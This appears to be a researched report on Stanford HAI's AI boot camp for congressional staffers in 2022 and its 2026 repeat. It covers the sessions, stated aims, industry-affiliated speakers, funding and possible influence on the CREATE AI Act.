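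The session was about reliability. Stanford HAI gave driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft as examples, and listed biased inputs, changing conditions and decisions nobody can explain as difficulties. The learning objectives in Lenhart's filing with the U.S. House of Representatives also cover the difference between robust and brittle systems. A robust system keeps working when conditions differ from those its designers tested, while a brittle one may work perfectly until it meets something unfamiliar, such as an oddly painted truck.

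Staffers were also to learn why developers cannot remove every risk, and why choosing an acceptable level is often political. For example, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions earlier will prevent more crashes but also send more aircraft off course unnecessarily. Engineers can measure both effects, but they cannot settle how many false alarms a prevented crash is worth.

It leaves out the other main meaning of AI safety, which concerns capable systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, or that people can no longer correct or shut down. None of the session descriptions in the booklet or either syllabus mentions loss of control or catastrophic risk from AI. The phrase "existential risk" appears once in the booklet, as a joke in an HAI employee's biography. The descriptions were written before the event, so they don't show what speakers said or what staffers asked.

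In the summer of 2023, VentureBeat reported that Senator Chuck Schumer planned a series of expert forums for senators, with existential risk among the topics.

### The same course four years later

Stanford HAI repeated much of the 2022 programme in August 2026. Brynjolfsson again spoke on work, King and Zou on data, and Ho on government, and the descriptions of their sessions had barely changed. The description of Brynjolfsson's session still presented the displacement of workers as a mainstream narrative and AI that assists them as the alternative. He spoke on August 10, two days before he and his co-authors published their summary of the widening gap for young workers.

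The new sessions reflect how the industry has changed since. They covered chips and computing power, robotics, and scientific discovery, and the climate session became one on meeting AI's demand for energy. HAI dropped the panels on disinformation and the arts, along with the addiction keynote, and replaced the virtual-reality visit with visits to a robotics centre and a national laboratory. China no longer had its own session, though the national security session included strategic competition. The topic of the main dinner changed from democracy to American industry, and the speakers were Rice, Li and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

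HAI had hardly changed the description of the safety session. Kochenderfer still taught it, now with the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo, and the examples were still driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft. Other sessions came somewhat closer to the risks missing in 2022. The governance session covered government institutes that evaluate AI, and one of its speakers, Rob Reich, had advised the US AI Safety Institute. A session on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, listed "delegation of control" among its concerns. At least one staffer, Daniel Park, would have wanted more. Park, policy counsel to Senator Josh Hawley, gave AI alignment and control as his special interest.

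## How the boot camp's aims and independence were described

### The aims HAI stated in 2022

When Russell Wald invited House staffers in July 2022, he told them the course would equip them to "think critically" about regulating AI. He used the phrase again in his 2023 invitation, which Lauren Lombardo of the House Oversight Committee filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2023), and Stanford HAI was still using it to advertise the 2026 course. The phrase does not commit HAI to a particular policy, since a staffer who thinks critically might favor a strict law or no law at all.

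Fei-Fei Li gave a second aim while speaking to the staffers. According to Stanford HAI, she said that people who don't work directly with AI find it hard to separate "the hype or gloom from what's really going on". At the boot camp, the speakers HAI had chosen decided which hopes and fears were exaggerated.

Wald told HAI's own reporter that good policy should "protect society while not stifling innovation". Most people in both parties would accept that goal, but they disagree about how much innovation to give up for how much protection.

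Li and her co-director John Etchemendy were more ambitious. In the booklet, published by Stanford HAI, they hoped staffers would take the lessons back to Washington "to shape and guide legislation". They also presented the course as a chance to network, and urged staffers to voice their own concerns and opinions. So HAI wanted to influence Congress, even if it named no bill. It also took a mild position on the values that should guide AI. According to his biography in the booklet, Wald's team equips policymakers to advance AI "with ethical and human-centered values".

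### Wald's explanations in 2023

A year later, Wald told VentureBeat that HAI was trying to give staffers tools for their own analysis, not tell them what to do. He spoke shortly before the second AI-only course, when ChatGPT had already made AI a major subject in Washington, so his remarks are weaker evidence of HAI's thinking in August 2022.

HAI advertised the course as bipartisan in 2022 but did not explain why that mattered. Wald later gave a reason for teaching both parties together, saying that AI was so powerful that letting "vitriolic politics" lead the way would be a huge problem. He said he thought in terms of teaching "those who want to learn" rather than Democrats or Republicans.

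This is a good reason to mix the parties, and the 2022 group was close to evenly split. But mixing them only protects against partisan bias. A course can give both parties equal room and still be slanted on questions that don't divide them much, such as whether the United States must stay ahead of China or whether Washington should spend more on university research.

Wald accepted that staffers could also learn about AI from Microsoft or Google, but he thought Stanford differed because it is an academic institution whose job is to teach, while Microsoft ultimately wants products that will sell. He also said Stanford could draw on professors from many fields. This is hard to dispute, since the 2022 speakers included a psychiatrist, a literary scholar and a specialist on the Chinese military. The contrast with Microsoft is true but incomplete. Stanford had no chatbot to sell, but it had other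 interests, and several of its speakers also worked for companies that did sell AI.

The speakers also told Congress what to do. HAI presented its report on the 2022 course as five insights for lawmakers. In it, the privacy researcher Jennifer King suggests limits on data collection, and Dan Schwartz, the education dean, lists things the federal government must do. There is nothing wrong with that, and staffers would probably have learned less from experts who withheld their conclusions. Wald's claim is more convincing if it means only that HAI had no official position it wanted staffers to adopt.

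### Press coverage before and after ChatGPT

Stanford wrote the only known news reports on the boot camp from 2022, though a brief item in a Washington newsletter would be easy to miss. HAI's article, published on August 12, quotes Li, Wald and several speakers, but none of the staffers. Stanford News' *AI boot camp for policymakers* is a one-sentence notice that repeats HAI's count of 25 staffers and its list of subjects.

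Outside interest came with the 2023 course. VentureBeat and the Washington Examiner wrote about it the week before it began, and Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post reported on it afterward. Tech Brew's *Hill staffers get schooled on AI* followed the week after and did not mention the 2022 course.

The new coverage added only a little about 2022. VentureBeat named four of the offices that had sent someone: those of Representative Dan Crenshaw, Senators Cory Booker and Alex Padilla, and the Congressional Black Caucus. The Post reported that hundreds of people had applied in 2023. If that means at least 200, the 40 percent rise Wald reported implies at least about 140 applicants in 2022, or nearly six for each of the 24 places. The course was evidently popular on Capitol Hill before ChatGPT came out.

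Much of what reporters described in 2023 was not in the first course. The additions that year included a three-hour exercise in which staffers acted as the National Security Council during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait.

### Speakers from industry

Tiku wrote that, for an academic event, the 2023 camp was "inextricably tied to industry". She noted that Li had worked at Google Cloud and sat on Twitter's board, that Google's James Manyika had spoken, and that executives from Meta and Anthropic had discussed industry's role in shaping AI policy. The programme from Stanford HAI (2023) supports her account and also lists a venture capitalist, Heidi Roizen, on the industry panel.

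Most of this was also true of the 2022 course. At least five of its 39 speakers and moderators held posts at Google, its parent company Alphabet, Salesforce or Anthropic. The titles below come from the agenda in Anna Lenhart's filing with the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Speaker | Company post | Role at HAI | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Norvig | Director of research, Google | Distinguished education fellow | Basics of AI |
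| James Manyika | Senior vice president, Google | Advisory council member and distinguished fellow | New developments in AI |
| John Hennessy | Chairman, Alphabet | Advisory council member | Industry panel |
| Jack Clark | Co-founder, Anthropic | Co-chair of the AI Index steering committee | Industry panel |
| Rachel Gillum | Vice president, Salesforce | None listed | Industry panel |

Google was especially prominent on the first day. One of its research directors gave the opening lecture, and one of its senior vice presidents took part in the closing conversation. Li, who spoke with him on stage, had been a vice president at Google from January 2017 to September 2018. She was also on Twitter's board during the boot camp and stayed until Elon Musk dissolved it that October. Her biography in the booklet mentions the Google post but not the Twitter one, which staffers might have wanted to know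 about because the course included two sessions on disinformation.

The table also shows how closely HAI and the companies were connected. Four of the five speakers had a role at the institute. On the industry panel, the ethics adviser Susan Liautaud and the moderator, Vilas Dhar, also had roles there, as members of HAI's advisory council. Nobody on the panel represented a regulator, a trade union or a consumer group. Since the panel was meant to cover how policy affects companies' growth, it would have been better with someone to argue the other side.

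Still, the speakers' industry posts do not prove that the course favoured industry. Norvig, as a textbook author, was an obvious choice to explain the basics. Staffers also heard pointed criticism of companies. King attacked how they collect data, Percy Liang criticised their secrecy, and Daniel Ho described a contractor that had refused to explain the flaws in its product. HAI also disclosed most of its speakers' company posts.

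Many of the staffers had already heard the industry's arguments. According to their biographies in the booklet, Lenhart had led an AI ethics initiative in IBM's federal consulting division, and Lori Prater, who worked for Representative Mike Kelly, had directed government relations for a trade association of large technology companies. Staffers with this kind of experience were probably harder to sway than newcomers.

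### HAI's interest in a national research cloud

HAI also had a less obvious interest because it had its own plan for a National AI Research Resource, earlier called the National Research Cloud, which would provide shared computing power and data. Training large models had become too expensive for most universities, and Stanford's researchers would have been likely users of the resource.

The booklet lists three papers that Wald had co-written. Two are about this plan: *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021) and a journal article, then forthcoming, with "A Blueprint for a National Research Cloud" in its title. The third argues for an AI research institute run jointly by several countries. Li was also involved, as a member of the federal task force then drawing up a plan for the resource.

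HAI held no separate session on the research cloud, but some of the teaching supported the case for it. Liang told the staffers that organisations like his Stanford centre had to be able to study how companies develop their models. Ho's story of the doctoral student without a GPU was also an argument for more public computing. Anyone persuaded by these talks would be more likely to support public spending on computing for researchers, whether or not the speakers mentioned the research cloud.

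The argument for the research cloud may well be right. If only companies can afford to build and examine the most capable models, the public must rely on them for much of what it knows about the risks. But while HAI was asking Congress for a programme that would help universities, it was also teaching the staff who would advise on it. Wald's contrast with Microsoft omits this. A university can have a stake in legislation without selling anything, and staffers may be less alert to that stake than to a company's.

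### Who paid for the course

Wald declared on the 2022 sponsor form that Stanford was the trip's sole sponsor and had accepted no outside funds "intended directly or indirectly to finance any aspect of the trip". These statements are fairly strong evidence, because anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts on the form risks prosecution.

It is less clear who funded the 2023 camp. Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, an automated summary of what seems to be Tiku's article, names the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation as the main funder. The foundation is a charity endowed by the founder of a technology publishing company. But Wald again called Stanford the sole sponsor on the sponsor form he signed in June 2023.

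Both accounts could be true. The foundation may have paid for the teaching and Stanford for the travel, or the foundation may have supported HAI's policy work without earmarking money for the trip. It may also have made its grant after Wald signed the form. Or the summary could be wrong. Whatever the explanation, a form that names Stanford as sole sponsor, including the 2022 form, may not show where all the money for a course came from.

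Dhar, the McGovern Foundation's president, moderated the industry panel in 2022, so the foundation had a connection to HAI by that August. None of this shows that the foundation paid for the 2022 course.

According to Best of AI, Wald said that his division does not take corporate funding. This applied only to HAI's policy staff, and it did not exclude gifts from people who made their money from companies. Tiku reported that HAI's donors included Reid Hoffman, whose start-up Inflection AI had released a chatbot that May. A gift from Hoffman would not be corporate money, but he had an obvious interest in how Congress regulated chatbots. Wald's rule offers some protection, because companies cannot pressure his division by threatening to withdraw funding. It does not apply to the speakers' outside jobs or to HAI's wish for a research cloud.

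### Evidence of an effect

There appears to be no published evaluation of the 2022 course. HAI asked staffers for suggestions at the closing dinner but has not released them. The cyber boot camps had started with the modest goal of moving staffers "from a three to a five". Without tests before and after the 2022 course, nobody can tell whether it achieved that.

The participant testimony is about the 2023 course. Agbeko Petty, a counsel on the House Judiciary Committee, told Stanford HAI that it had given him "a more nuanced understanding of AI's potential and risks". His praise may be sincere, but HAI chose whom to quote, and the course had changed since 2022. HAI also reported that former participants had gone on to leadership positions at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House science office. It didn't name them or say which course they had attended, and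 capable mid-career staffers often move into more senior jobs anyway.

Later attendance is somewhat better evidence, at least of the course's reputation. In 2022, HAI invited Esther Kahng of the Financial Services Committee and Dwayne Clark, then an aide to Representative Robert Aderholt. Neither has a biography in that year's booklet, but both are on the House participant list for 2023. Booker's office sent someone in both years, which it probably would not have done if it had thought the first course a waste of three days.

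The CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the National AI Research Resource permanently, is the most suggestive evidence of the boot camp's influence. Members of both parties introduced it in July 2023, less than a year after the boot camp. Its eight lead sponsors were Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Cory Booker and Mike Rounds, and Representatives Anna Eshoo, Michael McCaul, Don Beyer and Jay Obernolte. Heinrich, Booker, McCaul and Obernolte had each sent a staffer to Stanford in 2022. The bill would have created what HAI wanted, but it did not become law in that Congress.

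These offices were already interested in AI before the course. Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, and Obernolte has a master's degree in AI. In 2020 Heinrich helped introduce the bill that set up the federal task force on the research resource. Representative Anthony Gonzalez, whose aide Patricia Clarke attended the boot camp, also sponsored that bill. HAI was looking for staffers who worked on AI policy, so it attracted the offices most likely to sponsor AI bills. The overlap would be expected even if the staffers had learned nothing from the course.

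The staffers' jobs weaken the case further. Heinrich's aide at the boot camp, Oliver Riquelme, advised on defence, foreign policy and veterans, so he was not an obvious choice to draft a bill on research computing. McCaul's legislative director, Zachary Isakowitz, oversaw technology policy and is a more likely link. HAI had also briefed the offices of Heinrich, Booker and Obernolte in Washington during the same academic year, so even if the bill clearly reflected HAI's ideas, they could have come from a meeting rather than the boot camp. Lenhart's case is similarly difficult, because she had drafted several bills on auditing algorithms before she attended.

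It has since become harder to isolate the effect of any one course. LegiStorm found that privately funded travel related to AI increased significantly between 2022 and 2024. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) describes sessions for congressional staff at Princeton and Johns Hopkins, with about 50 staffers at Johns Hopkins. A staffer who attended Stanford's course in 2022 could have heard the same ideas in several other places by the time a bill was ready.

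HAI could have measured the boot camp's effect fairly cheaply. It had several applicants for each place, so it could have chosen randomly among equally qualified applicants, then given both those admitted and those turned away the same short test a few months later. That would have shown whether staffers learned anything that lasted, but not whether they used it in writing laws.
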